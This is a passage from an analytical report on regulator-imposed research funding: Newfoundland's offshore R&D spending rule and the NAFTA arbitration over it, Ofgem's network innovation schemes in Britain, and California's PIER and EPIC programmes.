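When companies found oil off Newfoundland in the late 1970s, unemployment there was about 15% and output per person was barely half the Canadian average. The provincial government wanted the province to gain skills that would outlast the oil. The federal and provincial governments created a joint offshore board (since 2025 the Canada–Newfoundland and Labrador Offshore Energy Regulator) through the Atlantic Accord of 1985. The Accord Acts, which put the agreement into effect, require every project to have a "benefits plan" that ensures spending on research and on education and training in the province, but they do not set an amount.

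The owners of Hibernia, the first big field, promised in 1986 to support local research institutions and to promote research on problems peculiar to the Canadian offshore, but they gave no figure. The board approved the plan, adding that such plans would evolve and that it would monitor the results. In 1997 it objected that the plan for Terra Nova, the second field, offered no measure of how much the owners would do. It approved that plan too, on condition that the operator report its spending every year along with estimates for the next three. The board could probably have insisted on a number then, since the owners needed its approval to go ahead.

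According to the Government of Canada's *Counter-Memorial* (2016), a pleading in defence of the rule, Hibernia's reported spending on research and training fell by almost half between 1998 and 2001. Terra Nova's owners forecast spending of C$300,000–400,000 a year until the end of 2004, roughly 0.02% of the field's later average revenue of about C$1.7bn a year.

The companies explained that an offshore project needs most of its research before production starts, when engineers are working out how to build a platform that can survive icebergs. The *Claimant's Memorial* (2016) of Mobil Investments Canada, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil, describes the research that the board later demanded as "unneeded". This is a reasonable account of what a mature field needs, but the governments had wanted research to benefit the province as well as the project.

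In 2001 a commissioner reviewing a third project, White Rose, urged the board to explain publicly how it interpreted the Accord Acts. The board showed the operators a draft rule in 2003 and, after the industry objected, invited them to suggest an alternative with a definite commitment. According to Canada, they never put one in writing. The board issued its *Guidelines for Research and Development Expenditures* on 5 November 2004 and backdated them to 1 April. It also made compliance a condition of the authorisations that Hibernia and Terra Nova needed to operate.

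### The formula

The board took its percentage from the industry's own behaviour. Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, measures how much oil and gas producers spend on research. The board divided this by the producers' revenue and averaged the result over five years. Each project then owed:

Required spending = five-year average industry rate × barrels produced × price per barrel

Producers across Canada spent about 0.6% of revenue on research between 1995 and 2000. A field that sold 100,000 barrels a day at C$80 each would have revenue of C$2.92bn a year, and at that rate would have to spend C$17.5m of it on research or training. If its owners would spend C$10m anyway, the rule requires them to spend another C$7.5m.

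A duty based on an industry average is less sensitive to the oil price than a fixed percentage, though only after a delay. If the price doubles and producers across the country keep their research budgets unchanged, the industry rate halves to 0.3%. After one such year the five-year average falls only to 0.54%, so the example field owes C$31.5m. After five years the average reaches 0.3% and the field owes C$17.5m again. Under Brazil's fixed 1%, the obligation would double and remain at that level for as long as the price did.

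Because the required rate is based on average research spending by oil companies across Canada, it falls if they cut their research. The rule therefore keeps Newfoundland's projects near the industry norm but does not protect research from a general decline.

The rate changed after 2004. The Government of Canada put Mobil's obligation at Terra Nova for 2012–2015 at C$5.5m. Mobil had a 19% stake, so the whole project owed about C$29m. Terra Nova earned C$20.3bn between 2004 and 2015, or about C$6.8bn in four average years, which implies a rate of roughly 0.43%. This is approximate because oil was expensive for most of 2012–2015, but Terra Nova had lost output after its operator shut two wells.

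Hibernia and Terra Nova together earned C$68.2bn between 2004 and 2015. At rates between 0.43% and 0.6%, they would have owed about C$290m to C$410m.

The board approved research projects before the work started, unlike the Brazilian regulators, which judge most projects afterwards. Owners who spent too little could make up the shortfall with later spending, pay into a research fund the board administered, or provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. If the board drew on the letter, the money went to a recognised research or education body.

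### The Canadian courts

The operators of the two projects sued in 2005. They argued that the board had unlawfully rewritten the plans it had approved, and that those plans required only the research each project needed.

The trial judge rejected this argument in 2007, pointing out that on the companies' reading they could meet their obligation by spending nothing and reporting it. Newfoundland's Court of Appeal agreed in 2008, holding that the Accord Acts make research spending compulsory, even for a company that thinks existing technology is good enough. The court also held that the board had approved both projects on the understanding that it would monitor spending and could demand more. The companies could have challenged those terms at the time, and the court would not let them do so after they had profited from the approvals. It saw the industry average as an assurance that the board's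 demands would stay moderate.

The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in February 2009. The board had held off enforcing the rule during the lawsuit, so it then told the operators what they owed for 2004–2008 all at once.

### The NAFTA claim

Chapter 11 of NAFTA allowed an investor from Canada, Mexico or the United States to claim damages from one of the other two governments before a panel of arbitrators. Mobil and Murphy Oil, two American companies with stakes in both fields, filed a claim under two articles of the treaty in 2007, while the Canadian case was still going on.

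Article 1105 requires a government to treat foreign investors fairly. The companies argued that they had legitimately expected stable rules. The tribunal rejected this in its main decision of May 2012, holding that the article does not stop a government from changing its regulations, even when the change imposes a significant burden. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the case, the companies would have needed to show that the authorities had made clear and explicit promises to attract the investment. There was no evidence that the authorities had done so, or that the companies had asked for a promise that the board would not issue new guidelines.

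Article 1106 bans "performance requirements", which include making an investor buy, use or give preference to local goods or services. Canada gave three reasons why the research rule was not one of these, and the tribunal rejected them all:

- Canada said that research and training were not "services". The tribunal thought the word was broad enough to include them.
- Canada said that owners did not have to buy anything locally. The tribunal accepted that a few kinds of spending might not involve local purchases, but found that in practice the rule required local spending.
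- Canada said that the owners could do the research themselves. The tribunal replied that a service does not have to pass from one company to another for the article to apply.

The three arbitrators agreed that Article 1106 covered the rule. Their reasoning depended on where the research had to take place. A duty to spend the same amount on research anywhere in the world would not force a company to prefer local services, so it would be much harder to challenge under this article, but it would have been of little use to Newfoundland.

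Canada still had a defence, because Article 1108 let each government exempt existing laws that conflicted with the treaty. Canada had listed the federal Accord Act and specifically mentioned its research requirement. The exemption also covered any "subordinate measure", meaning a rule made under a listed law, if it was made "under the authority of and consistent with the measure".

Two of the three arbitrators held that the 2004 rule had to be consistent with both the Accord Act and relevant earlier decisions made under it, including the approved benefits plans for Hibernia and Terra Nova. The act requires some research spending, and a rule that sets the amount seems consistent with that. But the approved plans contained no percentage. The majority concluded that the rule had substantially expanded the requirement to use local services, and that the need for prior approval of projects made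 the inconsistency worse. The rule therefore fell outside the exemption.

The third arbitrator, Philippe Sands, dissented. He pointed out that the majority read "the measure" in two ways within one sentence. The majority took it to mean the Accord Act alone when asking whether the board had authority to make the rule, but the act and the benefits plans together when asking whether the rule was consistent with the measure. Sands thought it should mean the act alone in both cases.

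Canada later also objected that the majority had in effect applied NAFTA's stricter test for amendments to an exempted law, even though Mobil and Murphy had accepted that the 2004 rule was not an amendment. Under that test, an amendment could not make the law conflict with the treaty more than it had before.

Outside lawyers also criticised the decision. *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013), a post on the University of Calgary's law blog, ABLawg, calls the majority's interpretation "absurdly narrow" in its title. In *Requiring foreign investors to spend specific amounts in R&D violates NAFTA*, the law firm Norton Rose Group regretted that the majority had not explained how to judge consistency in future cases.

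Sands's reading fits the wording better. The majority's reading does protect investors from a real danger, that a government could exempt a vaguely worded law from a treaty and later use it to demand any amount. But Canada had openly told its treaty partners that it was keeping a research spending requirement, and the board chose an average rate for the industry.

The tribunal found that the companies had no right to expect unchanged rules but still compensated them for a change. These two main conclusions are consistent because the first, under Article 1105, depended on what Canada had promised the companies, while the second, under Article 1108, depended on how much Canada had exempted from the treaty.

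### What Canada paid

| Claim | Period | Amount sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim, as filed | 2004 to the end of both fields | C$65.4m | Majority refused future losses |
| First claim, revised | 2004–2012 | C$34.0m | C$17.3m plus interest |
| Second claim, as filed | 2012–2015 | C$20.5m | Extended to later years, then settled |

The majority refused to award damages for the remaining life of the fields because this would have meant combining several uncertain forecasts. In February 2015 it awarded damages for 2004–2012 of C$13.9m to Mobil and C$3.4m to Murphy. Interest brought the total to C$19.0m. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost in February 2016 and paid that April.

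The majority made a second case likely by refusing to award future damages. Mobil began one before the final award, arguing that the breach continued for as long as the board enforced the rule. Canada replied that NAFTA gave investors only three years to bring a claim after learning of a breach and a loss, and that the first tribunal had already rejected the claim for these years. A new tribunal dismissed Canada's objections in July 2018. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the case, a later order let Mobil add its losses up to 2018 and its expected losses until the fields closed, as late as 2047. The two sides settled, and the case ended in February 2020. The government's summary does not include the amount Canada paid.

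NAFTA gave the owners of the same fields different rights. Suncor, a Canadian company, held 37.7% of Terra Nova and 20% of Hibernia, but it could not bring a claim under the treaty against its own government, so it had to obey the rule without compensation. For Mobil and Murphy, federal taxpayers covered part of the research cost.

### Did the rule add any research?

Mobil and Murphy could recover damages only for research they would not otherwise have done and for obligations they had not yet met. A company that wants a regulator to accept its spending will usually describe the work as valuable research, but here Mobil gained by arguing that it would never have paid for the work otherwise. Canada gained by arguing that the company would have done much of it anyway, although this would make the policy look less effective.

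*Award* (2015), the final ruling in the first case, which was administered by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, shows how hard this was to settle. The majority had to go through the disputed projects one by one, without a clear baseline of what the companies would have spent otherwise. It said that some of the uncertainty would have been avoided if the companies had paid the required amount into the board's fund. The companies had business reasons to run projects themselves, since they could use the results, and their spending earned federal tax credits and reduced the royalties they owed the province. The province therefore bore part of the cost of the research it had required.

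In 2009 Mobil forecast very little ordinary research spending at the two fields. By 2015, according to Canada's comparison, its actual spending was 219% above the forecast at Hibernia and 731% above it at Terra Nova. Spending rose as the fields aged, which undermines the claim that a producing field hardly needs research. The forecasts had also influenced the first tribunal. Its majority found that the rule had greatly expanded the owners' duties, relying partly on the gap between required and ordinary spending.

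The projects that Canada cited look like ordinary business. Hibernia's owners studied how to use the field's gas to recover more oil, and Terra Nova's operator investigated the sour gas that had forced it to shut two wells. Both projects might have gone ahead without any rule. When a tax credit is at stake, companies instead have an incentive to classify their work as research, as in a separate dispute over whether drilling a well at Hibernia qualified.

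The rule probably added little or no research spending at Terra Nova, where Mobil's estimate of its ordinary spending in 2012–2015 was higher than its C$5.5m obligation. At Hibernia, Mobil claimed C$18.7m for the same years. It held about a third of the project, so if the other owners had costs in proportion to their shares, the rule added at most about C$57m of research over the four years. Canada disputed a substantial part of Mobil's claim, saying that some of the spending exceeded what the rule required and some served Mobil's other projects.

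This is better evidence of additionality than anything available for Brazil, because the two sides had opposing interests and had to defend individual projects. It also shows that the same percentage can require real extra spending at one field and almost none at another in the same province. But the tribunals did not need to judge the quality of the research.

The prior approvals also mattered to the companies. Mobil had complained about them in the first case, but when the board stopped issuing them after the award in February 2015, Mobil complained that it could not plan its spending. The board resumed issuing them in January 2016. In a statement that Mobil submitted as evidence, Hibernia's research manager said the operator wanted approval before paying for work it would not otherwise do, so that it could be sure the spending would count. Brazilian power companies, which often wait years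 for a decision, have the same worry.

### Projects that accepted the rule from the start

The owners of White Rose and Hebron, the province's two newer projects, agreed to the research requirement when they applied for approval. The board approved White Rose in 2001, three years before it issued the percentage rule, so its owners must have agreed to follow guidelines that did not yet exist. Hebron's owners applied in 2011 and pledged C$120m under an option that lets a project propose its own programme instead of following the formula.

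The pledge looks like a good deal for Hebron's owners. The board estimated that the field held 707 million barrels. Selling all of it at an average of C$80 a barrel would bring in about C$57bn, and the pledge would equal 0.21% of that revenue. At a formula rate of 0.43%, the pledge would cost the owners more than the formula only if the average price were below about C$39 a barrel. The province got a commitment that does not shrink when the price falls, but it gave up the chance to receive more when the price rises.

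A rule that applies from the start of a project is easier to defend. The owners can include its cost when they decide whether to invest, and they cannot say that the government changed the terms later. Under the majority's reasoning, a new project also has no previously approved plan that the percentage could contradict. But a government that imposed a local research duty on a new project still needed a valid exemption under NAFTA, because Article 1106 applied to conditions on new investments as well as old ones.

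A regulator can sometimes add the rule when a company needs a new permission, as happened at Hibernia. When the owners wanted to change their development plan in November 2010, they confirmed that the guidelines applied to the whole project, and the board wrote compliance into the benefits plan. Mobil and Murphy had filed their NAFTA claim by then, and the amendment did not prevent the award.

The treaty that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended American investors' right to bring new claims of this kind against Canada, after a transition period that ran until 2023. Governments can still challenge each other over performance requirements, and other investment treaties contain similar bans on them, so the Newfoundland decision remains relevant to any country that requires foreign companies to do research locally.

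The neighbouring province of Nova Scotia has the same research clause in its 1988 offshore law. The province has produced far less oil and gas, and its last two gas projects stopped production in 2018, so a percentage-of-revenue rule there would now raise nothing.

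## What did Britain get by letting network companies charge customers for innovation?

Newfoundland's regulator set a minimum for research spending, whereas Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, sets a maximum. Ofgem's schemes are allowances, so a gas or electricity network that does no research breaks no rule but collects less from its customers.

Under some Ofgem schemes, each company has a budget and picks its own projects. Under others, companies compete for money and outside experts assess the bids.

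| Scheme | Start | Who chooses the projects | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Funding Incentive | 2005 | The company | 0.5% of its revenue a year |
| Low Carbon Networks Fund, small projects | 2010 | The company | Part of the fund's £500m |
| Low Carbon Networks Fund, large projects | 2010 | Ofgem, by competition | £320m over five years |
| Network Innovation Allowance | 2013 | The company | £258.5m for transmission and gas companies, 2026–31 |
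| Network Innovation Competition (electricity) | 2013 | Ofgem, by competition | £90m a year from 2015, then £70m |
| Strategic Innovation Fund | 2021 | Ofgem, by competition | About £500m, 2026–31 |

### The percentage allowance

Distributors, the companies that run local electricity networks, almost stopped doing research after privatisation. The Innovation Funding Incentive funded technical projects on a "use it or lose it" basis, according to Ofgem's slides *Innovation incentives for DNOs* (2006). Customers paid 90% of the cost in the first year and 70% by the fifth. Distributors also had to follow a good practice guide and publish an annual report.

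*R&D in UK utility regulation* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that Ofgem chose these shares so that companies would profit from individual projects. Under the five-year price control described earlier, a company lost 0.2 on a project that cost 1 and saved 0.4 a year, because it kept the savings for only two years. If customers pay 80% of the cost, the company pays only 0.2 and makes a profit of 0.6.

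A much worse project, saving only 0.15 a year, would still earn the company 0.1. Customers would have paid 0.8 and would need more than five years of savings to recover that.

Distributors spent £12.1m under the scheme in 2007/8, or 0.33% of their allowed revenue, according to Ofgem's *Reports by Distribution Network Operators (DNOs) on Innovation Funding Incentive (IFI)* (2009). That is roughly triple the 0.1% or so of turnover that they spent on research in 2001–03, an increase of about £8m a year in an industry with revenue of about £3.7bn. Some of the increase may be work that companies had previously done without recording it as research. Ofgem instead compares the 2007/8 figure with 0.08% in the scheme's first six months, which is a worse baseline because companies were only starting up then.

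Only one company, United Utilities, reached the 0.5% limit. Together the distributors left about £6m of a possible £18m unused, even though customers would have paid most of it. They probably lacked research capacity, which takes time to build, rather than money.

Ofgem also reported that the companies' projects had a combined net present value of £54m. This is weak evidence of success, because the companies made the estimates and the good practice guide required them to be positive.

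A second scheme, Registered Power Zones, let distributors earn extra revenue for connecting generators in new ways within approved areas. Ofgem's *Network price control schemes to promote research and investment extended* (2007) lists only three zones. In the Orkney zone, the distributor fitted more renewable power onto the existing undersea cable by adjusting generators' output to the capacity available, a method called active network management.

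The same announcement extended both schemes to 2015, because some projects took five years or more. Ofgem also proposed dropping a rule that limited a distributor's internal costs to 15% of a project's cost. The rule favoured projects that the distributor handed to a university over trials on its own network, although engineers usually need a trial before they will use something new.

### The competition

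Ofgem remained concerned that price controls favoured quick savings, and it designed the Low Carbon Networks Fund (LCNF) to prepare distributors for wind and solar power, electric vehicles and electric heating. According to *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancies Pöyry and Ricardo, companies bid once a year for a share of up to £64m for large projects. Ofgem kept another £100m to reward projects that companies delivered well or that were particularly valuable.

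The six distribution groups ran 42 small projects and 23 large ones. Ofgem approved about £250m for them, half of the ceiling.

The competition produced far bigger projects than the percentage allowance had. Distributors had more than 150 projects in early 2007 and spent £12.1m the following year, or roughly £80,000 per project. The fund's small projects cost about £0.7m each over their lifetime, and the large ones about £10.7m. Dann's *Low-carbon route to savings* puts the cost of one of the biggest, the Customer-Led Network Revolution in northern England, at £28.6m. A project of that size can test equipment and prices on real customers, which a few university contracts cannot do.

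It is less clear that competition led to bolder projects. The fund paid only for projects using technology already past the laboratory stage. From 2011 a project also had to have the potential to save customers money, which is hard to show for an untried idea. Companies had to meet delivery targets fixed in advance to earn their reward. Project partners and others in the industry told Pöyry that these conditions led to conservative projects and made it hard to change course midway. Brazil's power companies also had reason to be cautious, because they feared disallowance, but a British company knew before it started that Ofgem had accepted the project.

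The competition was not very fierce either. Only six groups could lead a bid, and nearly two-thirds of bids succeeded. Most of the failures in the first year happened because companies proposed the same ideas.

Competition did help with sharing results, because Ofgem made sharing a condition of the money. Of the partners and industry figures who answered Pöyry's questionnaire, 70% thought the fund had met its aim of spreading what companies learned, and none thought it had failed. But only 28% of the 157 questionnaires came back, and many of the replies came from organisations that had taken part in the projects. Pöyry judged that companies reported well on the large projects but less well on the small ones, which they had chosen themselves.

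Citizens Advice's *Capturing the findings on consumer impacts from Low Carbon Networks Fund projects* describes the published trial results as difficult to navigate and compare. The charity had to commission its own research to find out what the trials meant for households.

Distributors lose little by sharing results, but their suppliers compete with one another. Before the fund opened, a working group paper published by Ofgem (2009) warned that manufacturers would not invest if they had to give away their competitive advantage. About half of the project partners later told Pöyry that the fund had treated intellectual property appropriately. A quarter raised problems, mainly that the standard terms made participants give up too much, and small firms found this hardest.

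### Was the fund worth its cost?

Pöyry estimated that the fund would produce a net benefit of £1.1bn to £1.7bn by March 2031. The table shows the calculation in millions of pounds.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits reported by distributors | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Less the 20% expected without the fund | −360 | −480 |
| Less project costs | −275 | −275 |
| Net benefit | 1,165 | 1,645 |

Almost all of these benefits had yet to be realised. Those realised by March 2016 were worth £96m, about a third of the cost, and Pöyry stressed that its estimate of the rest was not a projection.

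The benefit figures came from the distributors, which stood to gain if Ofgem continued to fund innovation. Pöyry removed some double counting and compared similar projects, but it had no independent data to check the figures against.

Pöyry also did not discount the future benefits, because most companies could not say when the benefits would arrive. Spreading them evenly over the period and discounting at 3.5% a year, the Treasury's usual rate, reduces the net benefit to between £0.8bn and £1.2bn. Ofgem gave a figure of about £1bn, three times the cost, when it announced the results, which is within that range.

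The 20% is the least certain number. It comes from academics who judged that few of the benefits would have happened without the fund, because distributors had done very little innovation before it. Pöyry also tried 10% and 30%, which gave £1.3–2.0bn and £0.9–1.4bn. That is a narrow range for an educated guess. Much of the early benefit came from connecting wind and solar farms more cheaply, and the distributors credited the fund's lessons with only about 700 of the 17,000 megawatts of generation they connected in those years. The government was subsidising these generators, and they were pressing the networks to connect them with or without the fund.

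Still, on Pöyry's 20% assumption, the fund covers its undiscounted cost even if only about 15% of the lower forecast of future benefits arrives. Customers would also roughly break even if 85% of the lower total would have happened without the fund. The fund was probably worth its cost, but the claim that it returned several times as much relies on company forecasts up to fifteen years ahead.

Ofgem's larger claim, a benefit of £4.8–8.1bn if every network in Britain adopted the successful ideas, deserves less weight. The figure comes from multiplying the forecasts by the number of customers elsewhere, and the only evidence of such adoption Pöyry mentions is that at least one distributor was adopting a project developed by another.

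### Did trials become normal practice?

Critics of Ofgem's schemes usually complain that companies run a trial, publish a report and go back to working as before. Citizens Advice wrote in *Reviewing the benefits of the Low Carbon Networks Fund* (2016) that "the jury is still out" on whether the later allowance and competition were working.

Pöyry found that 37% of the roughly 120 techniques companies had tried were suitable for everyday use immediately, 41% were likely to be useful when the energy system needed them, and 22% needed much more work. Its summary describes the first group as already "rolled into" normal business, which is a stronger claim, because a technique can be ready for use before anyone adopts it. Benefits of £96m suggest that adoption was still limited.

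Some techniques changed how companies worked. Electricity North West, the distributor for north-west England, rewrote its connection process so it could offer generators managed connections, and it planned to use a new method of extending transformer life at 80 sites. UK Power Networks postponed a £1.25m upgrade at one trial site by monitoring transformer temperatures.

It is harder to blame the companies for the 41%. Before the fund opened, the government forecast a much faster uptake of electric vehicles and heat pumps than occurred. A distributor that has learned how to manage hundreds of cars charging on one street has no reason to use the method until the cars arrive. Other trials, such as those of getting households to shift their electricity use to other times of day, had disappointing results. Those results are useful, and customers would have lost more if companies had adopted the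 ideas anyway.

Weak incentives are another part of the problem. Pöyry estimated that about 55% of the lower benefit figure would go to someone other than the distributor, such as a wind farm that pays less for its connection. For the techniques most likely to enter normal use, the share was about 70%. In the earlier example, a company that pays 0.2 of a trial loses 0.2 if all the savings go to a generator. It may still run the trial for its reputation or because Ofgem expects it, but it has little reason to pay for a wider rollout.

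The fund led the companies to expand their innovation teams because customers were paying for them. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of technical staff in these teams rose from 27 to 90, and the number of commercial staff from none to 14. But the research the companies paid for outside the fund stayed roughly flat. Pöyry concluded that the distributors had moved from a "low" to a "moderate" level of innovation, but that many still did not think innovation was critical to their success.

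### Ofgem's changes after 2013

In 2013 Ofgem began to replace these schemes with two that covered gas and high-voltage transmission as well as local electricity. The Network Innovation Allowance replaced the percentage scheme, and the Network Innovation Competition replaced the fund's large projects. A separate mechanism could pay for rolling out proven ideas.

After Pöyry's report, Ofgem told the companies to deliver more innovation for less and cut the electricity competition's limit from £90m to £70m. The cut was mostly symbolic, because companies had applied for only £46.8m and won £33m under the £90m limit, according to the trade magazine Utility Week. John Scott, a director of Chiltern Power, told the magazine that there was no shortage of projects and blamed regulatory boundaries and red tape. Companies did not reach the limit when they chose projects themselves either, so money went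 unused under both methods.

The Strategic Innovation Fund later replaced the competition. Companies apply in three stages, from an early study to a large trial. Independent panels assess the projects, but Ofgem makes the final decision. To reduce bureaucracy, Ofgem now allows three rounds of applications a year.

Ofgem stopped giving every company the same percentage. The allowance in the price controls that began in 2021 was £278m, based on the companies' business plans, according to *Energy Innovation Summit*, published by their trade body, the Energy Networks Association.

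Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) continues this approach for the transmission and gas companies in the five years from April 2026. The companies asked for £328.6m and received £258.5m, about 0.9% of the £28.7bn of upfront investment that Ofgem approved. Ofgem first offered £215.4m, then raised it as companies sent better evidence. The allowance for SGN, a gas distributor, rose from £6.2m to £24.3m. Assessing each company separately stops Ofgem from giving money to those with no plan for it, but it also favours companies that are good at writing plans.

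Ofgem also barred gas companies from spending the allowance on hydrogen heating, hydrogen blending or carbon capture. The companies objected that this would slow progress toward the country's climate targets. Ofgem answered that gas customers had already paid for a lot of this work and should not pay for more while the future of gas was so uncertain. Because Ofgem renews the allowance every few years, it can drop a topic fairly easily.

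The new Strategic Innovation Fund, worth about £500m, deals more directly with adoption. Ofgem set aside £50m of it to speed up the use of proven ideas, including ones that companies developed outside its schemes. Companies normally contribute 10% of a project's cost, but Ofgem can waive this for risky projects that mainly benefit consumers and can ask for more when a project is safe. Outsiders will also be able to bring Ofgem ideas that would help customers but not the networks, though no network has to adopt them.

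These changes address the incentive problem that Pöyry identified. The general price control already lets companies keep part of any cost they save. National Gas, which runs the gas transmission network, keeps 39%, so adopting a technique that saves £10m earns it £3.9m. A network company gets no such reward when the savings go to a generator. The £50m implies that the reward for cutting costs has not been enough, and it means that customers may pay once for a trial and again for the company to use the result.

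Electricity distributors, which ran the original trials, are on a later timetable. Their current price control runs until March 2028, and Ofgem's *Decision on Network Innovation Allowance RIIO 2 Governance V4 Update* (2026) keeps them under the older allowance rules until then, with extra money for the last two years.

In 2016 Pöyry suggested that companies report every year on whether they had adopted the techniques they tried. In December 2025 Ofgem was still promising to fill gaps in adoption reporting. It also wanted clearer information on the membership fees some companies pay from the allowance and what they receive in return. The forecast benefits of the Low Carbon Networks Fund run to 2031, so there is still time to check them, but without regular adoption reports Ofgem would have to ask the distributors again.

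## What happened when public agencies spent the money in California and New York?

Britain's network companies choose and run many of the research projects that their customers pay for. In 1996 California instead gave the money to a state agency. Since 2012 the agency has shared it with the state's three big private utilities under one regulator, which allows an unusually direct comparison of public and company management. New York relied on a single agency.

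### California's first programme

Until 1996, California's utilities did most of the state's electricity research at their customers' expense. Lawmakers expected utilities to cut this research once they faced competition, according to a review by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2011), the legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The law that opened the market therefore required the three largest private utilities (Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric) to collect a flat "nonbypassable" charge on every kilowatt-hour, which customers could not avoid by changing supplier.

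Part of the money paid for the Public Interest Energy Research programme (PIER), which was managed by the California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency. The commission also chose the projects. PIER received at least $62.5m a year from electricity bills. A charge on gas bills, created in 2000, later added $24m. Utilities owned by cities and other public bodies had to raise comparable sums but ran their own research programmes.

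The state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), then stopped the private utilities from recovering most of their research costs from customers, because it feared that doing so would give them an advantage over new competitors. The utilities could still do research at their shareholders' expense, but they had little reason to. PIER therefore partly replaced research the regulator had made unprofitable, so its budget overstates how much research the charge added.

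### Why the charge lapsed

Panels of outside experts conducted the early reviews. The Energy Commission paid for the first review of its own work, the California Council on Science and Technology's *Independent PIER Review Panel Report* (2000). Six of the fifteen panel members for the Council's *Independent PIER Review Panel Report* (2005), including the chair, had also served on the first panel. They knew the programme well, but they were partly judging how the Energy Commission had responded to their own earlier review.

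In 2010 Alex Padilla, who chaired the state senate's energy committee, asked the California Energy Commission to name ten contracts that had achieved each of PIER's legal purposes. The commission's *Responses to April 22, 2010 Questions from Senator Alex Padilla* (2010) includes his questions. That August he also asked the Legislative Analyst's Office whether the state should renew the charge, which would expire in January 2012.

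The analysts interviewed regulators, utilities and research bodies and read PIER's own reports. They concluded that the Energy Commission had not demonstrated a substantial payoff from more than $700m of customers' money. The agency had claimed billions of dollars in savings, but it had credited PIER with all the savings from California's energy standards for buildings and appliances. PIER research had helped tighten some of these standards, but others dated from the 1970s. If, for example, the standards save customers $5bn and PIER contributed to changes that account for a tenth of that, at most $500m can be credited to the research, and less if the state would have made some of the changes anyway.

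The analysts also thought PIER funded too many kinds of research. The law required tangible benefits for electricity customers, but the Energy Commission had paid for work on deforestation, groundwater, salmon habitat and how climate change affects where birds live. ABC30's *Report questions California energy surcharges*, a local television report, said the analysts considered about 10% of the spending questionable, which would be roughly $70m.

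The analysts found that PIER's benefits were unproven, and did not estimate them. They accepted that the program had helped bring some products to market, including a floor cooling technology and roofing that stays cool in the sun. They recommended that the state keep funding energy research, with a tighter focus, an expiry date and regular evaluations.

One of the analysts' options was to let utilities recover research costs from customers again. They expected companies that had to watch their profits to choose more cost-effective projects than a state agency would. The utilities also faced penalties if they missed the state's energy targets. The argument is plausible only if utilities also pay part of the research costs, as Ofgem required in Britain.

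Renewing the electricity charge required a two-thirds majority in both houses, and its supporters fell short. The charge expired at the end of 2011, fifteen years after the legislature created it. The gas charge had no expiry date and continued.

### The regulator's replacement

Governor Jerry Brown wrote to the CPUC asking it to continue such programmes under its own authority. In December 2011 the regulator created the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC), which took effect on 1 January 2012, the day after the old charge ended. It set EPIC at $162m a year, more than twice PIER's electricity budget, because EPIC also replaced the old charge's money for renewable energy.

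The CPUC gave the Energy Commission 80% of the money, about $130m a year, and divided the other 20%, about $32m, among the three utilities. The utilities could spend their share only on demonstrating technology, which gave them about 40% of EPIC's demonstration budget. The CPUC reasoned that the utilities owned the networks where the trials would take place and might eventually buy the results. The Energy Commission had more experience with early research and no interest in any particular company's product.

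EPIC is a levy with something like an allowance attached, and customers pay the full cost of both. The CPUC must approve each manager's investment plan, originally every three years and now every five.

The CPUC also tried to stop the state from absorbing the money into its budget, as happened in Brazil. The utilities hold the money for research grants and transfer it to the Energy Commission only after a grant is approved. This leaves the state with less cash it could use to improve its budget balance.

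### The court challenge

Southern California Edison, which had to collect the charge and also received part of it, argued that the regulator had no power to create EPIC. The California Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in May 2014 in *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (Aldrich, 2014).

Edison first argued that the legislature had ended the policy by letting the old charge expire. The court held that a failed bill is weak evidence of what legislators intend, and that the rest of the law, including the instruction to collect a charge for research, remained in force. The legislature also knew how to stop a research programme, as it had in 2008 when it forbade the CPUC to collect money for a proposed climate institute. By contrast, it created a state fund to receive EPIC's money and later limited collections to the amount the CPUC had set.

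Edison also argued that a regulator may let a utility recover the cost of its own research but can't make customers pay for research done by others. The court pointed to an earlier programme on the health effects of electric and magnetic fields, which customers had paid for although the state's health department and the federal government ran it.

The most important question was whether EPIC was a tax. California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote for any change in state law that raises taxes, and voters had widened the definition of a tax in 2010. The court held that this rule did not apply because EPIC came from a regulator's decision, not a new law. It also held that EPIC was a regulatory fee, not a tax, because it collected no more than the research cost, was designed to benefit the customers who paid it and raised no general revenue.

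The first reason fits the wording of the constitution, but it lets a regulator impose a charge that the legislature could not pass. The cost test is a weak limit, since research costs whatever the regulator decides to spend on it. The other conditions are stricter. EPIC would start to look like a tax if the state used the money for general spending, so customers have a legal protection that Brazilian customers lacked.

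The requirement that the research benefit those who pay for it also limits its scope. In 2026 the Energy Commission asked to broaden an objective on the cost of charging trucks so that it no longer referred specifically to the private utilities' costs. The CPUC refused because a major focus of EPIC is benefiting those utilities' customers.

### The 2017 evaluation

The *Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) Evaluation* (2017), by the consultancy Evergreen Economics for the CPUC, was the first independent review of the programme. Only 19 projects had finished by the end of 2016, and another 250 were under way, so the evaluators could measure few results. Instead, they mapped the steps by which spending should lead to new technology and then to customer benefits, and checked how far the projects had got. They also interviewed project managers, contractors and outside groups, and compared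 EPIC with similar programmes elsewhere.

The table shows the budget they reviewed and the amounts the CPUC has approved for 2026–2030. The yearly amounts add up to $184.1m, slightly less than the regulator's total of $185m.

| Manager | Budget 2012–2017 | Yearly budget 2026–2030 | Share in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Commission | $696.8m | $147.3m | 80% |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | $89.0m | $18.4m | 10% |
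| Southern California Edison | $72.8m | $15.1m | 8% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | $15.5m | $3.2m | 2% |

All four managers complied with the rules, and the projects appeared to be on track. Every project supported at least one state energy policy, but the state had so many that almost any energy project would. The evaluators could not tell whether the projects together made a good programme, because nobody had decided which goals mattered most. They also found that EPIC focused less on bringing products to market than similar programmes did.

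The evaluators were more critical of the utilities. Many of the utilities' practices met the rules but fell short of those in comparable programmes. It was also hard for outsiders to learn what the programme was doing, because each of its four managers published its own annual report and there was no central list of projects. The evaluators recommended a single database and an independent body to coordinate the managers, and the CPUC set up a coordination group.

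### New York's single agency

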